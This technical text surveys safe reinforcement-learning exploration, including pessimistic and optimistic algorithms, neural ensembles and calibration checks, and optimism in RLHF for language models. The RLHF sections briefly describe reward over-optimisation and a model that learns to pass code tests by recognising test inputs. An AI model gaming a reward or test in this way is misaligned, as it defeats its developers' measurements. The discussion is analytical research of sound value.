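Without a known safe policy, the learner can't guarantee that its first episode will be safe. Liu and colleagues offer a second algorithm for this case, OptPess-PrimalDual, which requires only that some policy, not necessarily a known one, meets the limit by a known margin. It estimates costs optimistically, instead of raising the cost of each uncertain step, and tightens the limit by an amount that shrinks as learning proceeds. As in other Lagrangian methods, cost carries a penalty weight, and the tighter limit makes that weight rise faster. Later episodes are then overcautious and compensate for the early violations, so the total violation stays below a fixed bound however long the run.

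This bound applies only to the signed sum of violations. In the problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and with a margin of 1, its main term is of order 400 million before constants and logarithms, which would allow 40 million episodes at the maximum cost. The limit is also tightened so much at first that the theory guarantees a policy within the tightened limit only after about 40 billion episodes.

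The algorithm has a practical advantage over OptPess-LP in that it needs no linear programme, because at any fixed penalty weight it can plan backwards from the last step like an ordinary learner. Liu and colleagues say it is as efficient as the policy-gradient methods engineers already use.

CV-OPS, also by Stradi and colleagues, separates the unsafe period from the safe one. It first learns a baseline with a margin of at least ρ/2, allowing violations during the search, and then runs S-OPS. Its bound of order 1/ρ⁴ applies to the positive sum. An operator can manage a separate search more easily than violations spread over the whole run, because engineers can do the search in an empty hall and let people in only after it ends.

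### When to choose pessimism about harm

In the warehouse, the mixing robot needs 12,600 episodes to certify B. Over the same number of episodes, the robot with double optimism runs C for 78 and B for the rest. It completes about 306 more shifts of work than the mixing robot and has about 192 more collisions. Only about 13 of the extra collisions come from running C instead of B. The rest occur because B, although safe, has more collisions than A.

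If a collision does less harm than losing about 1.6 shifts of work, double optimism therefore gives the lower average loss. If the limit exists to protect people, the average matters less than the 78 episodes in which the robot runs a policy at two and a half times the permitted rate. Pessimism prevents these episodes if the confidence intervals hold and the robot has a baseline policy with a reasonable margin below the limit.

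The choice also depends on how the robot can test new policies. When it can raise a speed or a dose gradually, and harm changes smoothly, pessimism lets it learn while keeping every action within the limit. The method works best in this case, and drug trials that start from a low dose come close to it. When the robot can only mix finished policies, pessimism is suitable if the operator cares about the average risk per episode, as an insurer might, but not if a single episode of C is unacceptable, because even the cautious mixture may include C.

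In that last case, double optimism is no better, since it runs C openly. The robot should keep running A while engineers collect evidence on B elsewhere, for example in a simulator or an empty hall. Double optimism makes more sense when there is no baseline or the baseline's margin is tiny, and when people can tolerate exceeding the limit temporarily. With a margin of 0.01, A would have to make up 89% of a mixture with B even if A's harm were known exactly, and the robot would take far longer to learn that B is safe.

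## Applying the method with neural networks

A robot that steers by camera almost never sees the same image twice, so it can't count its visits to a state as the MDP methods do. A linear model rarely describes such a task well either. Engineers train neural networks to predict the next state, the reward or the cost. These predictions have no proven margin of error, so the learner has to estimate the margin too, and all its optimistic and pessimistic choices depend on that estimate.

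### What replaces the proved bound

The most common substitute is an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Their predictions tend to be similar where they have seen many examples and to differ elsewhere. The learner uses the mean μ of these predictions as its estimate and their standard deviation σ as its uncertainty. Its interval is μ ± βσ, where β is a multiplier.

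Suppose five networks predict that the warehouse robot will need 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 metres to stop. The average is 1.0 metre and σ is about 0.14. With β at 2, the interval runs from 0.72 to 1.28 metres. An optimistic plan assumes 0.72 metres and a cautious one assumes 1.28. In the earlier methods, β came from a theorem, but here a programmer usually picks it by trying several values.

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability distribution over its weights, which gives a distribution over predictions. Computing the weight distribution exactly is impractical for large networks, so practitioners approximate it, often with an ensemble of networks.

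With either approach, σ should measure only the uncertainty that more data could reduce. If the stopping distance varies at random on a dusty floor, more data won't remove that variation, and an optimistic learner that included it in σ would keep returning to the dusty spots. In a *probabilistic ensemble*, each network predicts both an average and a spread, so the learner can separate disagreement between the networks from random variation in the outcome.

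The theorems still hold under two main assumptions. The first is that the model is *calibrated*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within μ ± βσ for all states, actions and episodes simultaneously. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning* (2020), Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause point out that Gaussian processes provably meet this condition if the true dynamics are regular enough, but neural networks generally don't. They suggest recalibrating the networks by rescaling the intervals until they contain the outcome as often as they should on test data.

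But recalibration only corrects the intervals' average coverage, while the theorems assume that the intervals hold everywhere. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of one-step predictions, they will miss it on about 50 steps of a 1,000-step episode.

The second assumption is that the dynamics are smooth, meaning that a small change in state or action causes only a small change in what happens next. This is reasonable for a robot in an open aisle, but the robot's speed changes abruptly when it touches a shelf. The assumption is therefore weakest in collisions, the events the safety limit covers.

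### Planning with an imaginary control

UCRL2 searched over all MDPs that fit the data. With a neural network model, the learner would have to search over every function that stays within the intervals, which is intractable. Curi and colleagues avoid this in H-UCRL (hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning) by writing each plausible next state as

$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1$$

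where each component of the state has its own η. The planner treats η as an extra control, like steering or braking, that costs nothing to use. In the stopping example, η = −1 gives 0.72 metres, η = 0 gives 1.0 and η = 1 gives 1.28.

A standard program that maximises reward in a known system can then do the optimistic planning. It chooses the real action and the most favourable η together, but the robot carries out only the real action. As new data narrow σ, η has less influence on the plan. The only extra work comes from having more controls, since η adds one for each number describing the robot's state. With two real controls and six state numbers, the program chooses eight controls instead of two.

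Because the planner picks a new η at every step, it can chain many small strokes of luck. A favourable error of 1 centimetre per step adds up to half a metre over 50 steps. The regret bound reflects this. For T episodes of N steps, it is of order

$$L_\sigma^{N}\, \beta^{N} \sqrt{T N^3 I_T}$$

where L_σ describes how fast the model's uncertainty can change between nearby states, and I_T is the most uncertainty the model could encounter over T episodes. If L_σβ is 2 and an episode has 50 steps, the first two factors multiply to about 10¹⁵. The bound is also useful only if I_T grows more slowly than T. Curi and colleagues prove this for Gaussian processes but not for neural networks.

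The experiments used ensembles of five networks on simulated robots, with no safety limit, and were repeated with five random seeds. They compared H-UCRL with greedy planning, which averages over the uncertainty, and with an approximate form of Thompson sampling. In one task, the robot swings a pendulum upright and is rewarded only near the top, with a penalty for each movement. Without the penalty, all three methods succeeded. With a small penalty, greedy planning succeeded only sometimes, and with a larger one, only H-UCRL succeeded. A greedy planner leaves the pendulum hanging because small pushes are penalized without bringing any reward.

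H-UCRL also did better at a reaching task with sparse rewards and at making a simulated two-legged "cheetah" run. It had no advantage in two arm-control tasks where the reward rose steadily as the robot got closer to its goal. The extra exploration seems to matter mainly when rewards are sparse, actions are penalized or the movement is complicated. Curi and colleagues suspect that Thompson sampling did worse because five networks are enough to estimate a reasonable interval but too few for realistic random draws.

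The same optimism is dangerous near a shelf. If the planner predicts a stopping distance of 0.72 metres but the robot needs 1.0 metres, the robot will brake too late to avoid the shelf.

### ActSafe: a favourable model for exploring and a harsh one for harm

ActSafe, the learner in *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024; published at ICLR 2025), uses the same intervals to assume favourable dynamics when it decides where to explore and the worst plausible dynamics when it checks the safety limit. This is the neural counterpart of optimism-pessimism.

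ActSafe has two phases. In the first, it ignores reward. Among the policies that look safe under every plausible model, it runs the one that passes through the most uncertain states and actions, which enlarges the set of policies it can show to be safe. In the second, it maximises reward within that set. The first phase addresses the problem of the warehouse robot that ran only A and so never learned that B was safe.

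For Gaussian processes, As and colleagues prove that every episode stays within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the learner starts with a safe policy. Their proof of near-optimal reward requires a number of exploration episodes that includes a factor of T⁶/ε², where T is the number of steps per episode and ε is the permitted loss of total reward. With 1,000 steps and a permitted loss of 10, that factor is 10¹⁶.

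The neural version replaces the search for the worst model with a penalty, λσ, which it adds to the predicted cost of each step. It computes σ from the disagreement within an ensemble. A suitable λ would make the result a true upper bound on cost, but As and colleagues set λ by hand, so the theorem doesn't cover this version.

ActSafe incurred no cost while learning on a simulated pendulum with a Gaussian process. OPAX, which explores without regard to safety, and a version of ActSafe without pessimism both broke the limit, but reached a higher reward than ActSafe.

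The main test of the neural version used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot must reach goals among hazards. The robot saw only camera images. As and colleagues ran ten seeds with a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode. ActSafe exceeded the limit far less than three other safe-learning methods (LAMBDA, BSRP-Lag and CPO) but earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. In a harder set of tasks with sparse rewards, it exceeded the limit only once. Each check averaged costs over 50 episodes, so single episodes may have had higher costs.

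The claim of safety during learning does not cover the warm-up, which is the first 200,000 of 5 million steps, or 200 full episodes. During the warm-up, the learner collects data with no penalty for unsafe behaviour. As and colleagues compare this to a supervised setting, which for the warehouse would mean 200 shifts in an empty hall.

Another ActSafe experiment first trained the robot in one simulated environment for 300,000 steps, then altered its motors and the friction. The switch was not always safe without pessimism and a special optimiser that keeps policies away from the safety limit. With an ordinary Lagrangian optimiser, ActSafe exceeded the limit even after the initial training. Its safety therefore depends on the optimiser as well as on the uncertainty estimates.

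### SOOPER: falling back within an episode

In OptPess-LP, the learner chose between its baseline and a new policy before each episode. SOOPER, which Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, introduced in January, can switch in the middle of one. It needs a cautious *prior policy*, which may come from a simulator or from old records. Before each step, the learner adds two amounts:

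- the cost so far in the episode
- a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the robot takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy

If the total is below the limit, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the prior policy's action. Suppose the limit is 10 and the cost so far is 6. If the pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost is 3, the total is 9 and the robot goes ahead. If the estimate is 5, the total is 11 and the robot falls back. (The full method also gives later costs less weight.)

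A learner with only this rule might keep proposing risky actions and let the prior policy take over each time. SOOPER therefore trains its policy in simulated episodes that end wherever the real robot would fall back on the prior policy. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the total reward the prior policy would get from there. If the prior policy would get 3 and a safe detour would get 5, the learner takes the detour. SOOPER adds optimism through a bonus for uncertain states.

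When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high in both tasks they tested. With the early endings in place, the robot needed the prior policy less and less often.

They prove that with high probability the expected cost of every episode stays within the limit, and that regret over N episodes is of order Γ^(7/2)√N, where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the dynamics. The average regret per episode shrinks only if Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), which limits the result to very smooth dynamics.

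The proof requires a calibrated model and a prior policy that is at least as safe as the best policy from every state. The second condition is hard to meet. For example, a prior policy trained on slow driving may have no good response at full speed a metre from a shelf.

The theory also sets a very large penalty for uncertainty. With nine state variables, noise of 0.1, a β of 2, a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum cost of 1 per step, the multiplier is about 7,900. A disagreement of 0.01 then adds 79 to the cost of a step. Wendl and colleagues tried several multipliers on a simulated cart and pole. The larger ones kept the robot within the limit consistently but earned less reward than the smaller ones.

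Wendl and colleagues compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also falls back on a safe policy, and with two standard constrained methods, CRPO and Primal-Dual. They used five simulated tasks with five seeds each. In every task, the prior policy came from an environment with different dynamics. They reported the largest cost at any point in training, based on averages over 128 episodes. This is a much better measure than final cost, which doesn't show violations earlier in training. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five tasks and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so.

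They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, again with five seeds. The car's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout, and its final reward was about twice the prior policy's. This is still a forgiving test, but it gives stronger evidence than a simulator can.

### ORAC and COX-Q: optimism in the exploring policy

ActSafe and SOOPER predict the next state. Other methods instead train networks, called *critics*, to estimate the total reward and cost that follow an action. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses such critics in ORAC, which extends WCSAC. WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst episodes rather than the average over all episodes.

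ORAC keeps a target policy, which it will eventually deploy, and a separate exploring policy, which collects the data. At each step, the exploring policy shifts the target's action towards a high upper bound on reward and a low lower bound on cost. This is double optimism with critics in place of confidence intervals. The programmer sets the width of each bound. McCarthy and colleagues used 3 or 4 standard deviations for reward and 1 or 2 for cost, although the reward bound comes from only two critics. They also limit how far the exploring policy may move from the target and reduce that limit to zero over the run.

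The simplest test is a maze with a short path and a long one. The short path usually costs 2, but 15% of the time a guard is present and it costs 20. Its average cost is 4.7, which is below the limit of 5, but the worst 5% of episodes cost 20. The long path always costs 4, so a learner that considers the worst episodes should take it. ORAC found the long path with all ten seeds and WCSAC with six. When the guard appeared only 10% of the time, ORAC succeeded with eight seeds and WCSAC with three. A cautious learner can fail by doing nothing useful, and optimism reduced that problem in this maze.

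The results on larger simulated tasks, also with ten seeds, are less clear. PointGoal1 and PointButton1 are navigation tasks from the successor to Safety Gym. In CityLearn, the learner manages a building's energy use during power cuts.

| Task and episodes counted | Cost limit | Reward: WCSAC | Reward: ORAC | Cost: WCSAC | Cost: ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, worst half | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
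| PointButton1, worst half | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton1, worst quarter | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn, worst 5% | 720 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

The differences in reward on the navigation tasks are smaller than the spread between seeds. SAC-Lagrangian, a third method that limits only average cost, earned the most reward in CityLearn but went well over the limit in its worst episodes.

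All the costs in the table come from policies that had finished training. The learning curves come from periodic evaluations, so they don't show the total cost of the exploring policy's episodes. In their abstract, McCarthy and colleagues describe the exploration as "still satisfying the safety constraints", but we can't confirm that from these results. In their discussion, they acknowledge that ORAC "does not guarantee safe exploration" and aims for safety at deployment.

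*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) describes COX-Q, which is meant to control the cost incurred during exploration by adjusting both the direction and the length of the exploratory shift. While the estimated cost is within the limit, the shift follows the optimistic estimate of reward. Once the estimated cost is over the limit, the method allows only directions in which the optimistic estimate of reward doesn't fall and the optimistic estimate of cost doesn't rise.

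The learner then shortens the shift to fit the remaining budget. Suppose the limit is 10, the estimated cost of the current action is 8, and a full shift would add 4. The learner takes half the shift, which brings the estimate to 10. If the estimate is already over the limit and the shift would raise it further, the learner doesn't shift. It also reduces the maximum shift length when the costs of recent episodes have been too high.

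The length rule uses the critics' average prediction, not an upper bound. Such critics tend to underestimate cost, so the learner discards their lowest predictions.

Li, Kooij and Spaan tested COX-Q on running robots with a speed limit, on navigation among moving hazards and in a driving simulator. They report that the final policies were safe and that the safety cost during data collection was controlled. They also warn that this control fails when the critics are wrong, especially early in training. A warehouse would therefore need extra protection during that period, when a doubly optimistic learner does most of its harm.

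### When other people react to the robot

All these methods treat the surroundings as fixed, but a forklift driver may speed up when the robot hesitates. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, extend H-UCRL to this case by modelling outside actors such as the driver as an adversary whose actions also affect the next state.

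The adversary that reduces reward the most may not be the one that reduces safety the most. A forklift parked across the aisle stops all work but causes no collision, while one that cuts in front of the robot may cause a collision but interrupt little work. A Lagrangian method adds reward and safety into one score, so it considers only one adversary. The new method, RHC-UCRL, instead applies a large fixed penalty to any shortfall in safety and no penalty when the requirement is met.

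The agent is doubly optimistic, so it can break the limit while learning. The adversary picks its actions from pessimistic estimates. Ganguly and colleagues prove that regret and the positive sum of violations both grow more slowly than the number of episodes, provided the model is calibrated and the dynamics are smooth. As with H-UCRL, the regret bound includes β raised to the power of the episode length.

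In the reported experiments, RHC-UCRL met the safety requirement for almost the whole run, unlike an earlier version with no safety constraint. The adversary has to take real actions during training, so a warehouse would need a simulator or test drivers.

### How miscalibration shows, and how to check for it

An optimistic learner with calibrated intervals breaks the limit mostly where the ensemble disagrees, and the violations become rarer as it collects data there. If the intervals are miscalibrated, violations cluster where the networks agree on a wrong prediction. Suppose all five networks were trained on dry floors and predict stopping distances between 0.95 and 1.05 metres, but the floor is wet and the true distance is 1.5 metres. Even a cautious planner drives too close, because its estimate of uncertainty is almost zero. An exploration bonus based on disagreement is also nearly zero,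 so it doesn't lead the planner to collect the data that would correct the error.

Planning makes this worse because the planner selects for the ensemble's errors. Suppose the ensemble wrongly classifies 2% of 1,000 unsafe manoeuvres as safe and correctly classifies 80 others as safe. Then 20 of the 100 manoeuvres available to the planner are unsafe. If those 20 have higher rewards, the planner will choose them over the safe ones.

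The first check is coverage on episodes that the networks didn't train on. An engineer computes a 95% interval for the total cost of each of 100 such episodes and counts how many actual costs fall outside their intervals. About five should fall outside. If the intervals were correct, 15 or more would fall outside in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so a count that high would mean the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place.

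Overall coverage can hide failures in particular conditions. If 200 of 10,000 test steps are on a wet floor and the intervals miss in all 200 but nowhere else, coverage is still 98%. The engineer should also count misses separately by speed, location and floor condition, and among the predictions on which the networks agree most closely. The test episodes have to come from the current policy, since each new policy takes the robot to new states. A supervised trial is the safest way to collect them.

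The second check is to count violations by stage of training. Suppose a run has 5,000 episodes and a cost limit of 25 per episode. If the first 200 episodes have a cost of 60 each and the rest have a cost of 20, the average is 21.6, which is under the limit even though the early episodes exceeded it by 7,000 in total. Violations that persist after the ensemble's members agree are a sign of miscalibration.

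The evidence that these checks work is indirect. Wendl and colleagues call their ensemble's uncertainty estimates reliable, but the experiments they cite measure reward and cost, not coverage. A robot can stay within its limit despite poor intervals if its prior policy is cautious enough. Wendl and colleagues give this explanation for a test in which SOOPER stayed safe under random disturbances to its controls. Their results and those for ActSafe show that more pessimism leads to fewer violations, so it makes sense to widen the intervals when a check fails. Showing that coverage predicts harm would require measuring both in the same runs.

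A small number of runs also leaves the failure rate uncertain. If none of five seeds breaks the limit, a failure rate of up to 45% per run is still plausible at 95% confidence. With ten seeds, the figure is 26%.

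## Optimism about a learned reward in language models

The warehouse robot can count its collisions and measure how much work it completes, but nobody can directly measure how helpful a chatbot's answer is. Developers therefore usually train language models on an estimate of helpfulness. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to predict which one people would prefer. The language model then learns to write responses that score well on the reward model. The prompt is the state, the response is the action, and the language model is the policy. For problems with checkable answers, such as maths, an automatic checker can replace the reward model. Optimism here means favouring responses whose reward is uncertain but might be high.

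### Why optimism needs fresh feedback

Suppose people rate responses from 0 to 1. A reward model trained on their ratings estimates that type X responses score 0.60 ± 0.05 and type Y responses score 0.50 ± 0.40. The upper bounds are 0.65 for X and 0.90 for Y, so an optimistic learner writes type Y responses.

If people rate these new responses, the interval for Y shrinks. With the 2/√n margin, the intervals correspond to 1,600 ratings of X and 25 of Y. If the averages stay the same, Y's upper bound falls below 0.65 after another 153 ratings, and the learner switches to X. By then, mistakenly choosing Y has lowered the total rating by about 15, or 0.10 per response.

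If the developers instead freeze the reward model, Y's upper bound stays at 0.90 and the learner chooses Y indefinitely. The argument for optimism was that an optimistic choice either turns out well or corrects an error, but a frozen model never corrects its errors. Scoring more responses with it doesn't help, because the scores contain no new information about what people want.

Choosing responses by a frozen reward model's score favours those the model overrates, even without an optimistic bonus. Suppose 1,000 types of response all have a true reward of 0.50, and the model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest-scoring type will then score about 0.82, although it is no better than the others. As training continues, the score keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, which researchers call *reward over-optimisation*. Optimism makes the problem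 worse by adding the largest bonus where the model has the least data and is most likely to be wrong.

Developers usually limit the damage by penalising the language model for moving away from a *reference model*, normally the version from before this training. The penalty is a constant β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this penalty is

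$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where r is the reward of response y to prompt x. If the reference model writes X and Y equally often and β is 0.1, a learner that uses the upper bounds as rewards writes Y 92% of the time. The penalty limits how far the learner follows an error, but it doesn't correct the error.

### Three optimistic methods from 2024

The best-known optimistic methods build on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which has no separate reward model. DPO instead uses the formula above in reverse, to work out rewards from the language model itself. A response has a high implied reward if the language model is much more likely than the reference model to write it. Training adjusts the language model until these implied rewards fit people's comparisons.

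In online DPO, the language model keeps writing new pairs of responses for people or another model to label. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) call this passive exploration, because the language model discovers an unusual response only if it happens to write one. They prove that this can fail even with only two possible responses, if the reference model rarely writes the better one. With β at 0.01, online DPO may stay at least 1/8 below the best possible value for about 134,000 rounds.

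XPO adds one term to the DPO objective. In each round, the current model writes one response, the reference model writes another, and a labeller picks the better one. The new term lowers the probability of the reference model's responses, which leaves more probability for responses the reference model seldom writes. If the labels show that one of these is poor, the ordinary DPO term lowers its probability again.

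*Value-incentivised preference optimisation* (VPO) and *self-exploring language models* (SELM) appeared at about the same time. As *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out, all three methods have essentially the same objective:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r}\left\{\ell(r, D) - \alpha J^{*}(r)\right\}$$

The first term measures how badly a reward function r fits the labels D. The second is a constant α times the value that the best policy would have if r were correct. The learner therefore looks for a reward function that fits the data reasonably well and gives its best policy a high value. This is similar to how OFUL picks favourable weights for a linear bandit, except that the learner never calculates a confidence interval.

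In this objective, adding 10 to every reward raises the predicted value by 10 without changing the fit, because it doesn't change which response people should prefer. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (VPO; Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by requiring the average reward under a fixed "calibration" policy to be zero.

The table compares XPO and VPO with versions of DPO without an optimism term, after three rounds of training. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard report the percentage of comparisons a model wins, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

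| Method | Benchmark | DPO | With optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| XPO | Arena-Hard | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| VPO | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| VPO | MT-Bench | 7.46 | 7.61 |

These gains are small. Xie and colleagues warn that results on the two chat benchmarks can differ by 3 to 4 points between training runs, which is more than XPO's advantage. Cen and colleagues say that VPO beats DPO on AlpacaEval, but they compare each method's best round, where VPO scores 22.5 and DPO scores 22.2. *Self-Exploring Language Models* (2024) reports consistent improvements on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

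The labels in the XPO and VPO experiments came from other models, not from people. New labels from a model correct the language model's implied rewards only towards the labelling model's ratings. If the labelling model wrongly rates confident answers higher, exploration gives the language model more opportunities to learn that bias.

The theoretical guarantee is also weak when rewards vary widely. Xie and colleagues prove that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy without the exponential dependence on 1/β that slows online DPO, but their error bound includes a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of possible rewards. When R is 5, this factor is about 22,000. The factor comes from the usual model of human comparisons, in which the chance of preferring the better response depends on the difference in reward. Under this model, people prefer a response that is better by 5 in 99.3% of comparisons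 and one that is better by 6 in 99.8%, so it takes many labels to tell these differences apart. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* proposes a different kind of exploration to remove this factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) changes how the learner samples responses and obtains a regret bound that is polynomial in all the model's parameters.

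*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that the bonuses in XPO, VPO and SELM don't produce real optimism about uncertain responses. The benchmark results can't settle this, because a method that only made responses more varied might achieve similar gains.

### Rewarding rare answers to checkable problems

With a checker, the learner gets feedback on every response it writes, with almost no effort. The reward is typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found that during ordinary training with this kind of reward, a model eventually solves fewer of its training questions than the original model would with the same number of attempts. The model learns to repeat one answer to each question it has solved, and its answers to unsolved questions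 become repetitive too.

A UCB bonus could counteract this, but a learner can't count visits to every possible chain of reasoning. Song and colleagues count final answers instead, since the original model gives fewer than 50 different answers per question on average. If the model has given an answer N times to a question, that answer earns a bonus proportional to 1/√N.

This simple bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test results. UCB was designed for noisy rewards, where an option that fails once may still be good. A checker's verdict has no noise, so one trial is enough to show that an answer is wrong, and a bonus for trying it again doesn't help.

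Song and colleagues therefore subtract a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a positive bonus until the model has given it four times, and a penalty after that. The table shows the percentage of test questions that the models answered correctly on a single attempt, at each method's best point in training. Each column covers one model and one set of training questions.

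| Method | Llama, MATH | Llama, DAPO | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 23.1 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 40.3 |
| Simple UCB bonus | 23.6 | 21.4 | 37.9 | 39.7 |
| UCB bonus minus a constant | 24.2 | 24.3 | 39.5 | 41.9 |

The adjusted bonus did best in all four cases, though by no more than 2.5 percentage points. It didn't always preserve variety: when the Llama model trained on DAPO had 32 attempts at each question, it solved 44.8% of them with the adjusted bonus and 47.4% without any bonus. A second method, which penalises repeated answers within the same batch, kept more variety at the end of training.

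A model could also exploit a bonus by attaching an unusual final answer to its usual reasoning. To prevent this, Song and colleagues leave the final answer out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning that leads to it.

Optimism is better justified when a checker supplies the reward than when a frozen reward model does, provided the checker measures what the developers want. Checking maths answers against a known solution comes close to this, but tests for code often don't. If a program can pass by recognising the test inputs, a bonus for novelty makes the model more likely to discover this trick, which the checker then rewards.

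### Pessimism when the data are fixed

When nobody can collect more labels, the learner can use lower bounds instead. These are 0.55 for X and 0.10 for Y, so a pessimistic learner writes X. If Y's true reward is 0.80, neither a pessimistic nor an optimistic learner could learn this from the same fixed data.

Changing one sign makes VPO pessimistic, so that the learner looks for a reward function that fits the labels but gives a low value. Cen and colleagues prove that the resulting policy has the best worst-case value when reward functions that fit the labels poorly are given less weight.

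The VPO paper tested pessimism on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by pairing each correct answer in the training data with each of the wrong ones. DPO's accuracy dropped significantly after 1,000 training iterations and kept falling, while pessimistic VPO kept its accuracy. This supports pessimism for fixed data, but the labels came from an answer key, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a reward model is wrong. VPO's pessimistic term also pulls the language model towards the calibration policy, much as the usual KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model. Some of the benefit may come from this extra restraint, whether or not it reflects uncertainty.

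*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies pessimism to harm. Its method, HC-RLHF, learns separate models of helpfulness and harm, maximises helpfulness under a deliberately strict limit on harm, then tests the trained model's safety using an upper confidence bound. In experiments with three small language models, it produced safe models with high probability and could improve both helpfulness and harmlessness compared with earlier methods. The test applies to the finished model, so it doesn't limit the model's harmful responses during training. If the test relies on the learned model of harm, it will also miss any harm that this model doesn't detect.

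### Harmful responses during exploration

The main results for XPO, VPO and outcome-based exploration cover chat quality, general knowledge, summarisation and maths. They don't measure how often the models wrote harmful responses while exploring, so we can't tell from them whether optimism increases harm.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do measure safety throughout training, but their method has no optimistic bonus. It explores by making small random changes to the language model's parameters and asking people to compare the responses before and after each change. Every version that writes responses, including these temporary ones, must meet the limits on average harmlessness. The method maximises

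$$\text{helpfulness} + \eta \sum_i \ln(\text{margin}_i)$$

where each margin is the distance from one of the harmlessness limits, and η sets the strength of the second term. Each halving of a margin costs the same amount, so the model would have to pay an infinite cost to reach the limit. The learner uses a lower confidence bound on each margin and never takes a step large enough to use up more than half of it. If the starting model is safe by a known margin and some technical conditions hold, every version stays within the limits with high probability.

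Chen and colleagues tested the method on a language model with 3 billion parameters and compared it with a Lagrangian method.

| | Lagrangian method | Safe exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Versions over the limit during training | 43.5% | 0% |
| Smallest safety margin | −0.51 | 0.025 |
| Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start) | 2.94 | 2.74 |

The safe method achieved about two thirds of the Lagrangian method's gain in helpfulness. But it trained only eight parameters, and a run used about 157 million simulated judgements. The theoretical bound on the number of human judgements is even larger. For eight parameters and a permitted error of 0.1, it is over 300 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

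The experiment used the same learned model of harm to supply the safety judgements and to measure the results, so it couldn't detect harmful responses that the model misclassified as safe.

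## Checking whether mistakes can be undone

In the examples so far, the learner always gets another try. The warehouse robot starts its next shift as usual after a collision, and a language model that writes a poor response receives another prompt. The case for optimism depends on this, because the learner can correct an optimistic mistake only if it is still running afterwards and can still reach the better option.

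The theorems assume in one of two ways that mistakes can be undone. UCBVI and OptPess-LP work in episodes, and each episode starts afresh whatever happened in the last one. UCRL2 runs without restarts but assumes *ergodicity*, which in this literature means that the learner can get from any state to any other. If a robot can drive off a loading dock but can't climb back up, the diameter in UCRL2's regret bound (the longest expected trip between two states) is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Researchers call a set of states that a learner can enter but never leave a *trap*.

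A limit on harm per episode isn't enough when the harm can't be undone. If every collision destroyed the robot, it would last ten shifts on average under a policy exactly at the warehouse's limit of 0.10. Even under policy A, which collides in only 2% of shifts, the robot would have a 13% chance of surviving 100 shifts.

### One irreversible choice

Suppose a known policy earns 0.6 per period for ever. An untried policy earns 0.9 per period for ever with probability p, and otherwise destroys the system, which then earns nothing. An optimist compares 0.9 with 0.6, so it tries the new policy however small p is, unless its bounds rule out the 0.9 outcome. A learner that maximises expected reward tries it only if 0.9p is more than 0.6, so p has to be above 2/3.

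The threshold would be far lower if a failure lost only one period's earnings and the system could then return to the known policy. Over 1,000 periods, the trial would risk 0.6 once for a possible gain of 0.3 in every period, so it would be worthwhile for any p above about 0.002. An optimist that ignores p would then nearly always be right. When failure is permanent and p is 0.10, the same choice cuts expected earnings from 0.6 per period to 0.09.

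An operator with 1,000 identical systems can make a permanent failure tolerable by testing the policy on only one of them. If the policy either works on all of them or destroys any system that uses it, the test is again worthwhile for any p above about 0.2%. Testing on one system doesn't help if the failure can spread to the others, as a battery fire in a warehouse can.

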